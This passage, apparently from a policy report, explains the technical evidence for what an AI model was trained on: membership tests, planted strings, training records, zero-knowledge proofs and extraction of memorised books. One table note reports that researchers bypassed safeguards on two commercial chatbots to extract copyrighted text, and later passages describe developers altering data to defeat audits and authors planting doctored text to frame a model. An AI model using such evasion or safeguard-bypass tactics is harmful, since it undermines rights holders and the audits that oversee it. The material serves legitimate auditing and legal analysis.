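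How much the source of a copy matters depends on the law. A newspaper complaining that a developer copied its wording without permission may not care which website the copy came from. Liu and colleagues found that tests can detect the presence of *some* version very reliably, with an AUC of 0.98, which might be all the newspaper needs. But a membership test can't show which source the developer used. That is crucial if the developer had a licence for the agency's version, or if one website had opted out of text mining and another had not. It is also crucial under S. 232, which treats private and advertised rents differently.

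### Can anyone measure the false positive rate?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this kind of evidence has a deeper flaw that better tests won't fix. To accuse a developer fairly, a claimant needs to know how often a model that was not trained on the disputed text would produce a score this suspicious. The direct way to find out is to train the same model many times without the text and count how often such a score appears. An outsider doesn't have the data, code or money to do this for a commercial model.

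Testers therefore run the test on other texts instead, ones that the developer didn't use, and count how many it flags on the one model that exists. Zhang and colleagues show with a simple example that this can be badly misleading. Suppose that a model not trained on a certain text would, by chance, have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, while its loss on every other unused text would always be 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag the first text as training data half the time, but the false positive rate measured on the other texts would be zero.

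Choosing better comparison texts helps only partly. A tester could compare articles from just before a model's cutoff date with articles from just after it. This works only for recent articles, and the developer may have collected that source years before the cutoff. A publisher could instead compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but the finished article differs from the drafts in quality, and publishing it changes the rest of the web.

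For example, suppose J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites that often mention Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

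A court could order the retraining that an outsider can't afford. The OLMo 2 experiment shows that this can work, since a run with the data in a different order was almost as good a comparison as the perfect one, but it covered only one stage of training for a small model. Few judges would order a company to repeat a training run for one of today's largest models. A judge who can get the data and code can usually have an expert search the data for the disputed text instead, which is simpler. If the data is gone, neither searching nor retraining is possible.

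Another reply is to use statistics to limit the share of false accusations among the items a test flags. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proposes doing this by measuring how well each item fits the pattern of texts known to be unused. The method helps when the disputed texts resemble the known unused ones, but Zhang and colleagues say a claimant can't guarantee that resemblance. Such control can also make a test miss items that were used. When Banaei and colleagues applied a standard version at 5% to their well-matched documents, their main test identified none of the used ones.

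A membership test can be useful evidence even if its error rate for a particular text and model is unknown. Courts accept plenty of evidence without a measured error rate. Nobody knows how often a particular eyewitness is wrong, for example, and a civil claimant only has to show that something is more probable than not. If a test rarely flags similar texts that weren't used in training, a positive result is some reason to suspect that the text was used. But much of a statistical test's persuasive force comes from its stated error rate. An expert who tells a jury that "the chance of a false positive is 1%" is making a claim about this text and this model that the evidence usually can't support.

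The argument is also weaker for ordinary texts than for the ones people sue over. If a claimant picked a text at random from many similar ones, the rare unlucky cases would average out, and the rate measured on the others would be roughly right. Zhang and colleagues rely on this principle when they recommend that owners plant random strings, known as canaries, before publication. But claimants normally sue over their most valuable works, which other people have quoted, reviewed and imitated the most.

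### What a court or regulator could infer

In a lawsuit, people may also try to defeat the test. Ertan and colleagues model the dispute as between a prosecutor who presents a text and a test result, an accused developer who controls the training data, and a judge who must set the threshold. They found that rewording texts before training weakens the tests considerably. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really is a Member?* that tampering with public data can make tests give wrong answers.

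Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership tests are insufficient on their own for copyright auditing. The OLMo 2 results support this, even without any tampering, for a single document that the developer probably used only once. A positive result from a careful test could reasonably strengthen a case already supported by a download log or an engineer's message. It should not be the only evidence, and it falls well short of clear and convincing evidence.

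A test could be more useful at the start of a case. A positive result would help a copyright owner justify the good-faith belief that the TRAIN Act would require for a subpoena. A false positive would make the developer search its records. False positives would be riskier under the French Senate's bill. If courts accepted a membership score as enough to trigger the bill's presumption of use, a developer that had kept no records could lose a case because of a false positive.

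These tests are most useful to regulators who have access to records. An official who suspects a pricing vendor of training on rivals' leases could rank 10,000 files by score and look up the top 200 in the vendor's logs first. The official doesn't need to know the exact false positive rate, since checking the logs will reveal most of the mistakes. Someone who has only the model can't check the hits this way.

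A court that admits a membership inference test should ask how the expert chose the comparison texts. They should come from the same source and period as the disputed works, and a classifier with no access to the model should be unable to tell the two groups apart. The expert should have searched for near-duplicates and should disclose every work tested, including those that tested negative. A publisher that tests 500 articles that were not in the training data, at a 1% false positive rate, can expect about five positive results and could base a lawsuit on those five alone.

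The same caution applies when a developer offers a negative result in its own defence. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the main test missed more than 96% of the documents that the researchers had added only once. A vendor that had trained on Harbour's leases could commission a fair test of any one of them and would probably pass.

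## Evidence prepared in advance: planted strings and records made during training

Owners can avoid a membership test's unknown false positive rate by making several versions of what they plan to publish, releasing one at random and keeping the rest secret. Developers can also keep records during training that would be hard to fake afterwards.

### The rank test

Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and picks one at random. It puts that string in the code of its web pages, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it, and keeps the other 999 secret. When a developer releases a model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from most to least predictable.

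A model that was never trained on the pages may still find some strings easier to predict than others, for example because one might resemble a common product code. But the draw was independent of the model, so the newspaper had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing the string that the model finds easiest to predict. If the newspaper accuses the developer only when the published string ranks first, its false positive rate is 0.1%. If it decides beforehand to accept any rank in the top ten, the rate is 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove that with *N* strings and a cut-off at rank *k*, the rate is at most *k*/*N*, because at most *k* strings can rank in the top *k*.

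This method doesn't require retraining the model or guessing which other texts are similar enough to compare. It requires a truly random draw, and publishing the string must not change the rest of the training data. A hidden random string meets the second condition because nobody reviews or quotes it.

A positive result can be strong evidence. If the published string would rank first in half of the cases where a developer trained on the pages, ranking first is 500 times as likely with training as without it. Even if the other evidence put the probability of training at 1%, this result would raise it to about 83%.

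The owner could cheat, for example by inventing the 999 alternatives after seeing which strings the model predicts poorly. A court should therefore ask for proof that the owner fixed the list and made the draw before publication, ideally with a third party doing the draw. As with membership tests, the owner should also disclose every test it ran.

Unlike membership tests, planted strings could also show which copy of a text the developer used. A news agency could give each client website its own string. A site that adds an opt-out on 10 March could change its string that day, and a model that learned the new string must have been trained on a copy made after the opt-out. But each string would have to appear often enough for the model to learn it.

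### How often a string has to appear

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added random strings to documents and used those documents to train models with 70 million to 410 million weights. Marking more documents improved detection, but made little difference beyond about 200. Longer strings and larger models also made detection easier, while larger training sets made it harder.

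Wei and colleagues then found a natural experiment in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. Its training data included StackExchange posts containing file fingerprints, which are long, random-looking strings that programmers use to identify files. They compared BLOOM's loss on these with its loss on new random strings of the same kind. Fingerprints that appeared more than 90 times were reliably detectable at a false positive rate of about 5%. Some with 128 characters were unmistakable after only 12 appearances. Two that appeared many times within a single document were hard to detect, so spreading a string across many pages makes it easier to detect.

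In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) got much weaker results from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 3 trillion tokens. They planted made-up passages in books, much as mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch copyists. A trap of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times in a book gave an AUC of 0.748. With 100 repetitions the AUC fell to 0.639, and traps of 25 tokens were barely detectable even with 1,000 repetitions.

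At an AUC of 0.748, a planted trap would rank about 250th out of 1,000 on average. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap also total 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. No novelist would add that much repeated text to a book, but a newspaper could hide the copies across thousands of web pages.

The two studies' results may differ in large part because their models were trained on different amounts of data per weight. BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per weight, and the smaller model on about 2,300. The recent model with 8 billion weights that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on about 1,900 per weight, so the smaller model's discouraging result is probably the better guide to models like that one. Detection also depends on the type of string. Meeus and colleagues found that the AUC for their longest, most repeated traps rose from about 0.65 for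 predictable passages to 0.8 for surprising ones, which suggests that random characters would work better than readable text.

### What deduplication and cleaning do to the marks

Developers usually remove duplicates before training. Most remove only whole documents that match, so a string repeated across many different pages stays in the data. Removing shorter duplicate passages would delete the string, but this takes a lot of computation on terabytes of text. Meeus and colleagues also found that common quality filters left their traps in place, and that a crawler used for Common Crawl collected a trap hidden in a web page. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly so that deduplication misses them.

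These findings concern routine cleaning. The same paper acknowledges that a determined developer who knows about traps could remove them. Rewording the text, which weakens ordinary membership tests, would presumably remove a hidden string. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use the pages.

Owners can try marks that are harder to strip out. Wei and colleagues also replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Readers can't see the change, but a simple program can reverse it. The lookalikes also make the text less useful to legitimate users. In a later experiment, they cut one model's score on a trivia test from 67% to 46%. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts in ordinary prose. These survive filtering better, and an owner can check for them by asking a chatbot a question, without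 the model's probabilities. But a newspaper could hardly print false facts, and readers might repeat them elsewhere.

Harbour Homes could have put the same random string in all 400 of its leases, which is far more than the 90 appearances that were enough for BLOOM. The string might expose a vendor that trained a language model on the full text of the leases, but not one that extracted only the addresses, dates and rents.

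### Comparing whole collections

Because a single document leaves only a faint trace in a model, Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference, which combines several membership tests and compares a whole collection with a held-out set that the developer never had. The comparison is fair only if the held-out texts were chosen at random, so an author's unpublished drafts cannot serve as the held-out set.

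*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a way to create a proper held-out set before publication. A language model rewrites each document several times, using a different secret key each time to influence its choice of words. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private. To test a model, the owner checks whether the public version of each document is more predictable to the model than the private ones, then combines the differences in one statistical test.

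They tried this by further training a model with 1 billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens. The new data included rewritten questions from four benchmarks. Each question appeared only once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the total. The test detected all four, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007. Dataset inference detected two at most, even with a separate set of unseen questions. About 600 questions were enough for a p-value of roughly 0.001.

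No repetition is needed because the evidence comes from many documents rather than one string. But the signal weakened as the researchers added more training data, and they didn't train a model from scratch on trillions of tokens. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were usually enough with an ideal comparison model, but Banaei and colleagues needed 87 when they could compare only against the public copy saved before that stage of training.

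Unlike hidden strings, visible wording also has the weakness that other websites may quote the public version word for word, and a model could learn the wording from them. Rastogi and colleagues argue that publishing one version affects a model's familiarity with all the versions equally, because they mean the same thing. That works for reviews and summaries, but not for exact quotations.

Authors may object to the rewriting. Researchers who reviewed 40 rewritten abstracts of their own papers found 28 acceptable or better than the original, and wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. Rewriting might suit benchmark makers and some publishers, but few novelists. It also can't help with works that are already published, which include most of those in current lawsuits.

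### Committing to a dataset

A developer can make later changes to its declared dataset detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. If a pricing vendor deposits its dataset's fingerprint with a regulator in January, it can't delete Harbour's leases in June and present what remains as the original without the regulator being able to detect the change. If the vendor arranges the fingerprints of individual files in a tree, it can also prove that one file is in the dataset without revealing the others.

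Depositing a dated fingerprint of the data takes very little effort and would be useful wherever a date decides whether training was lawful. For example, RealPage may train on some unexpired leases only if they appear in a sufficiently old backup. A fingerprint deposited when RealPage made the backup would prove that the backup existed by then. A dated fingerprint of a web crawl could also show that a developer copied an article before its owner opted out.

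However, a fingerprint doesn't show that the model was trained on that dataset. The vendor could remove the leases, deposit the fingerprint of the clean dataset and train on the original.

### Re-running part of the training

To make that connection, a developer can keep a training transcript, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines as the training data in the order it was used, the training settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so a verifier repeats only a few segments and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. Researchers first proposed this "proof-of-learning" to settle who owned a model. Others soon showed that a cheat could fake a plausible transcript, for example by choosing convenient starting weights or arranging the data to steer training towards an existing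 model.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes computing the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, which blocks these known attacks. Changing even one document changes both, so someone trying to cheat can't adjust the data to reach a chosen result.

They also found a way to check every segment with little computation. A model is temporarily better at predicting the data it has just trained on, so each saved copy should do better on the data listed immediately before it. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run, not counting any segments that are repeated. The main experiments used a model with 124 million weights.

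This check can't reveal data missing from the list, because the verifier doesn't know what to test. When the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one segment, the check missed it. The addition did make the weights change unusually fast, and repeating the segment exposed it. But repeated runs on real hardware never match perfectly, and a small enough addition can't be distinguished from that normal variation. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations", and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains.

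*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every update instead of occasional copies. At each step, it fingerprints the data and the weights, signs the entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can alter an earlier entry unnoticed. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. For a model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to the training time. The practical version assumes that developers can't tamper with the recording program, even though it runs on their own machines.

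### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the recorder or show anyone the data. The developer publishes commitments, which are fingerprints of the dataset and the final weights. It then proves mathematically that it knows a dataset that matches the first fingerprint, and that training on this dataset produces weights that match the second. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines the proof this way for models built from decision trees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, ZkAudit, in which an auditor can later query the committed dataset and receive proven answers. Harbour could in principle ask whether its leases were in the dataset and learn nothing else about the vendor's data.

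The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. The developer has to express every calculation as equations over whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one update of an image model with 10 million weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that another system handled networks with tens of millions of weights.

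VeriLoRA works with language models of up to 13 billion weights, but only for fine-tuning that leaves those weights fixed and trains a small add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving each update takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. At the higher figure, proving 1,000 updates would take nearly three days. If the same ratio applied to a full training run of 100 days, the proof would take about 274 years on the same hardware. Checking a proof is much faster. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked the final proof of a fine-tuning run in under 0.2 seconds.

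| Method | What it can establish | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with partial re-runs (Choi and colleagues) | The listed data broadly fits the saved weights | 124 million weights in the main tests, 1 billion in others | 1.3% of training, plus re-runs |
| Signed record of every update (Liu and Sharma) | Which data went into each update, if the recorder is sound | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time |
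| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Liang and colleagues, VeriLoRA) | Every update used the committed data | Tens of millions | 882 seconds per update for one model with 10 million weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | Every update to the add-on used the committed data | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per update |

Liang and colleagues' own system is much faster because it proves only the model's loss on texts an auditor chooses, not the data used to train it. They estimate that proving the main calculations for a model with 13 billion weights would take 131 seconds. Such a proof could still help with the rank test. A developer that doesn't reveal its model's probabilities could commit to the weights, receive the newspaper's 1,000 strings, and prove the loss on each without handing over the model.

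### Proving that nothing else was used

These records are much better at showing that the listed data was used than that no other data was. A vendor or whistleblower needs only one authentic entry to prove that a Harbour lease was in the training data, but the vendor needs a complete record of the training run to prove that none was.

Spot checks rarely find small gaps. Meeus and colleagues' model processed more than 15 million tokens at each update. If a lease is 2,000 tokens long, all 400 leases total 800,000 tokens and would fit in one update. A verifier who repeats a random 1% of updates would miss that update 99% of the time. If the vendor instead spread the leases over 400 updates, the verifier would have a 98% chance of repeating at least one of them, but might not be able to tell the effect of one extra lease from hardware variation unless the run was exactly repeatable.

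A training record also leaves out any training done before the record began. SpeakLeash could document every step of its work on Bielik, and the data used to train the Mistral model it started from would still be unknown. To prove that a model was not trained on particular data, the record has to start from random weights or from a model with an equally complete record.

Even with all the data available, whether a document appears in it depends on what counts as a match. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data to make sure that their test documents were new, and replaced 156 that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it. They accept that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. A vendor could prove that no file in its dataset exactly matches a Harbour lease, even if the dataset contains the same rents in a spreadsheet.

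In principle, a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would rule out unrecorded data, but such proofs are impractical for large models. For now, whether developers can prove compliance depends heavily on how much prohibited data a law tolerates. They could give reasonable evidence that undeclared data did not make up 5% of a training run. But S. 232 would prohibit even a single nonpublic lease in the training data, and no practical record can reliably rule that out.

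## Extraction and attribution: tracing a model's output to its training data

Most authors and developers haven't planted strings in their books or deposited fingerprints of their data, respectively, but a model's output can still be evidence of what it was trained on. If a chatbot writes out three pages of a novel, those pages were probably in its training data. Extraction means getting a model to output text or images from its training data. Data attribution starts from an output and estimates which training items caused it, and by how much.

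### Extraction as a probability

The usual test takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. In the simplest version the model always picks its likeliest next token, so the answer is yes or no. But chatbots normally choose at random among several likely tokens, so it is more informative to ask how often the model would produce the passage:

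P(passage) = p(t<sub>1</sub>) × p(t<sub>2</sub>) × … × p(t<sub>50</sub>)

Each p is the probability of the correct token, as in the loss formula for membership tests. If all 50 are 90%, the model has a 0.9<sup>50</sup> chance of reproducing the passage, or about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per token, it would do so about 60% of the time. At 50% per token, which is still good guessing for ordinary prose, it would take around a quadrillion attempts.

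Nobody has to make those attempts. A tester who can see token probabilities runs the passage through the model once and multiplies.

The yes-or-no test misses a good deal of extractable text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that one of Meta's early Llama models reproduces word for word about one time in seven. The model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the book, so the yes-or-no test counts the passage as not extracted. Counting just two near-copies along with the exact text raises the probability to at least 36%. For OLMo 2 32B, a larger relative of the open model in the membership experiment, allowing small differences raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

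### Books in open models

Copyright cases are about particular works, and averages across many works hide the differences between them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and measured how much of the text fell within passages that the model would reproduce with at least a given probability.

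| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

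All three models had both books in their training data. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, so this evidence would have helped J.K. Rowling far more than him. Across random passages from Books3, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%. Meta could truthfully cite that figure even though Rowling could just as truthfully cite 90.9%.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The exceptions were often very popular titles, which other websites quote at length. Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist* in pieces, compared with 4% and 6% for models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Developers' choices, such as how thoroughly they remove duplicates, also affect how much a model memorises.

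Reproducing a book in 50-token pieces is not much use to a reader, who would need half the book to prompt the other half. For *Harry Potter*, however, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B just six tokens from the opening line and had a program repeatedly search for the most likely continuation. The only other text they supplied from the book was its chapter headings. This produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case.

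Uneven memorisation is a problem for class actions, which need claims that authors have in common. The *Bartz* class worked because the parties could identify the books from download catalogues. A class of authors whose books a model had memorised would need a separate test for each book, and even one author's books can give different results.

### Books in commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them between mid-August and mid-September 2025, using thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. The only text they supplied was a short piece of each book's opening. They counted a passage only if it ran to at least 100 matching words in nearly exact form. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

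| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. The figures may not hold for the newer models that have since replaced all four.

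*Harry Potter* was again unusual. Claude also produced over 94% of *1984* and of two public-domain books, but most tests on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Extraction failed at the start on all four models for *The Duchess War*, the most obscure title. It also failed, as expected, on a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained.

A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700.

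The effort needed to extract a text could matter in court. Cooper and colleagues, in their 2025 study, think the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce the text, and weaker when someone, perhaps a plaintiff's lawyer, has to work hard to get it. Cost also affects whether the output could replace the book. Few readers would pay $120 for an imperfect *Harry Potter*. Three-quarters of it for $2.44 is cheaper than a paperback, but readers would presumably prefer a complete copy.

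### What a match proves

A long match proves retention, because the model can't output a page of a book unless its weights encode that page. It usually proves inclusion as well. Researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a good language model will get shorter passages right by guessing.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false positive rate, based on the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were no better than guesses. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the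 newer passages turned out to be text that had been in the training data.

They propose making this comparison a condition of any claim. The expert scores the disputed passage and *N* similar passages that the model can't have seen, then calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

With 5,000 unseen passages, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 5,001, calculated as in the rank test for planted strings. Unlike a planted string, though, the disputed passage wasn't drawn at random, so the guarantee depends on the unseen passages being comparable to it. Membership tests have the same weakness, but it matters much less here, because a model is so unlikely to produce a page of text verbatim without having memorised it that a somewhat poor comparison won't change the conclusion.

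Researchers have already disputed whether short matches should count as extraction. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that commercial models, after some further training, could reproduce up to 85–90% of certain books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid because it counts any run of five words that matches the book, pooled over 100 attempts at every excerpt, and because the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. A model told that Frodo and Sam went down to a marsh at night may well produce some of the author's phrases by chance. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also didn't test its procedure on books published after the models' training. In one of its experiments, further training on invented stories still gave a score of 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the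 paper treated as close to zero.

Cooper's criticism is one side of the argument, and Cooper co-wrote both book studies above, which use rival measures. But the objection to five-word matches looks right, and the missing test would have been the way to answer it. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction. Cooper went public because people involved in current or planned lawsuits wanted to cite the headline figure, but they would do better to cite the long passages.

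### Completing text that was not in the data

Even a genuine match doesn't always mean that the developer trained on the claimant's copy. In Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study, Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had plausibly learned from other sources. Similarly, seven large models from different companies had memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both widely quoted online.

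*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tested whether a model's ability to complete a passage shows that the passage was in its training data. The researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens whose second half it could complete from the first. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. The strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages, and a model trained on the remaining data completed about 1% of them. That filter removed nearly a third of the training data.

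The surviving completions have ordinary explanations. Many were templates, such as a genealogy site's page asking where the Irish McSweeney family came from, which exists for thousands of other surnames. The researchers searched the data for text resembling a sample of the survivors and found near-copies every time. The completions that remained under the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case where a model had independently composed somebody's prose. The completions were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar search of a small OLMo 2 model's data, which found many passages the model could complete, especially software licences and other boilerplate.

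In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues object that the 2025 experiment treats text as absent from the training data when near-copies of it are still there. They are right, but the paper reporting the experiment acknowledges the near-copies, and the disagreement is mostly about what "in the training data" should mean. Under either definition, a long and distinctive completion shows that the developer trained on that wording or something very close to it. Like a membership test, it can't show which copy the developer used, so it won't settle a case that depends on a licence or an opt-out.

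A dishonest developer could exploit the gap. In a second experiment, the researchers trained existing models on altered versions of a recent text, for example with half the tokens replaced by random ones. None of the altered versions shared a long run of tokens with the original, yet even a model with half a billion weights learned to reproduce the original exactly. A search of the training files for the text would have found nothing. Someone could also use the trick against an honest developer. Mangaokar and colleagues describe an author who plants doctored text online so that a membership test wrongly indicates that a model was trained on the author's novel, and then sues. Presumably the same author could instead plant text that leads the model to complete a passage from the novel.

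Extraction is still proof of retention, which was the issue in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. If a model writes out a song, the song can be recovered from the model, whichever training files it came from.

### When extraction fails

A failed extraction is poor evidence that the developer didn't use a text, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on. It is also poor evidence that the model has retained none of the text, because the result can depend on the length of the prompt. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens. A refusal is even weaker evidence, since GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* but its weights may still hold the second.

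Models memorise some text that cannot practically be extracted. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. After removing quotations from older works, they took the probability the model gave to the new novel's most likely passage as the threshold for memorisation. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that it would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts. The thresholds for the books in this experiment ranged from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>. Even at the highest threshold, a passage would take about seven times the age of the universe to appear, at a thousand attempts a second.

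The 68.5% figure is less certain than the 12.3% because it depends on the highest score in a single comparison book and has no known error rate. If it is right, laws will differ in how they treat the remaining 56%. A name that hard to extract would hardly count under the GDPR or the American rule on health-data chatbots, since nobody could realistically recover it. American copyright law is less clear, because its test of whether a machine could make the work perceptible doesn't specify how many attempts are allowed.

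Extraction also requires an output long enough to recognise as training data. A model that recommends rents returns a number, which is too short to contain 50 tokens of a lease. It may be more useful for Harbour Homes to ask whether its leases changed that number.

### Retraining without the item

The reference standard for that question is to train the model again without the leases and compare:

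effect of the leases = output of the model trained with them − output of the model trained without them

This definition is simple, but the experiment takes an enormous amount of computation for a large model. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, retraining the 1.6-billion-weight model in the deletion experiment took about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Retraining the model mentioned earlier, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, would take over 2,000 times as many, and each run tests only one item or group of items. Two runs on identical data also differ if the order of the data changes, so an expert would need several runs with the tested data and several without it to separate a small effect from chance.

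Duplicates can hide the effect of data. Suppose two landlords supply the same file, and having it raises a recommended rent by $100. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each landlord's data appears to have had no effect, although together they raised the rent by $100. The deletion experiment had the same problem with text, as passages survived deletion because near-copies remained.

Economists have a standard solution, the Shapley value, which credits each source with the average of what it contributes when added, across every possible order of adding the sources. Each landlord's file contributes $100 when added first and nothing when added second. Each file is first in half the orders, so each gets $50 of credit. Calculating this exactly means training a model on every combination of sources. With ten landlords, there are 1,024 combinations, which would take about 17 hours for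 a small pricing model that trains in a minute. With twenty, there are over a million.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an item without retraining. For a model with weights θ, trained on *n* items, the estimated change in an output *f* when item *z* is removed is

change in *f* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f*(θ) · H<sup>−1</sup> · ∇L(*z*, θ)

The rightmost term, ∇L(*z*, θ), measures how strongly, and in which direction, the item pulls on the weights. H is the curvature of the training error, meaning how sharply that error rises as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by H<sup>−1</sup> converts the pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move, and ∇*f*(θ) gives the effect of that movement on the output.

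The simplest possible pricing model has one weight, the average rent. If 100 leases average $2,000 and one of them is for $3,000, the formula predicts that removing it would lower the average by $10, and the actual fall would be $10.10. The formula is this close for a single lease, but it is less accurate for large groups. Suppose 40 of the 100 leases are Harbour's, all at $2,300, and the other 60 are all at $1,800. The 40 separate estimates add up to a fall of $120. The average would actually fall by $200, from $2,000 to $1,800, because each removal makes the remaining leases count for more.

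Applying the formula to large neural networks introduces other errors. It assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights could reduce the error, but developers usually stop earlier. Experts also have to approximate the curvature, because for a model with 8 billion weights H would have 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. Computing the influence of every training item takes about as much work as one pass through the whole training set, so they often examine only a shortlist. In 2023, Anthropic researchers estimated influence this way for models with up to 52 billion weights. These estimates are better for ranking likely sources than for putting a dollar figure on any one of them.

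### Matching outputs to a known collection

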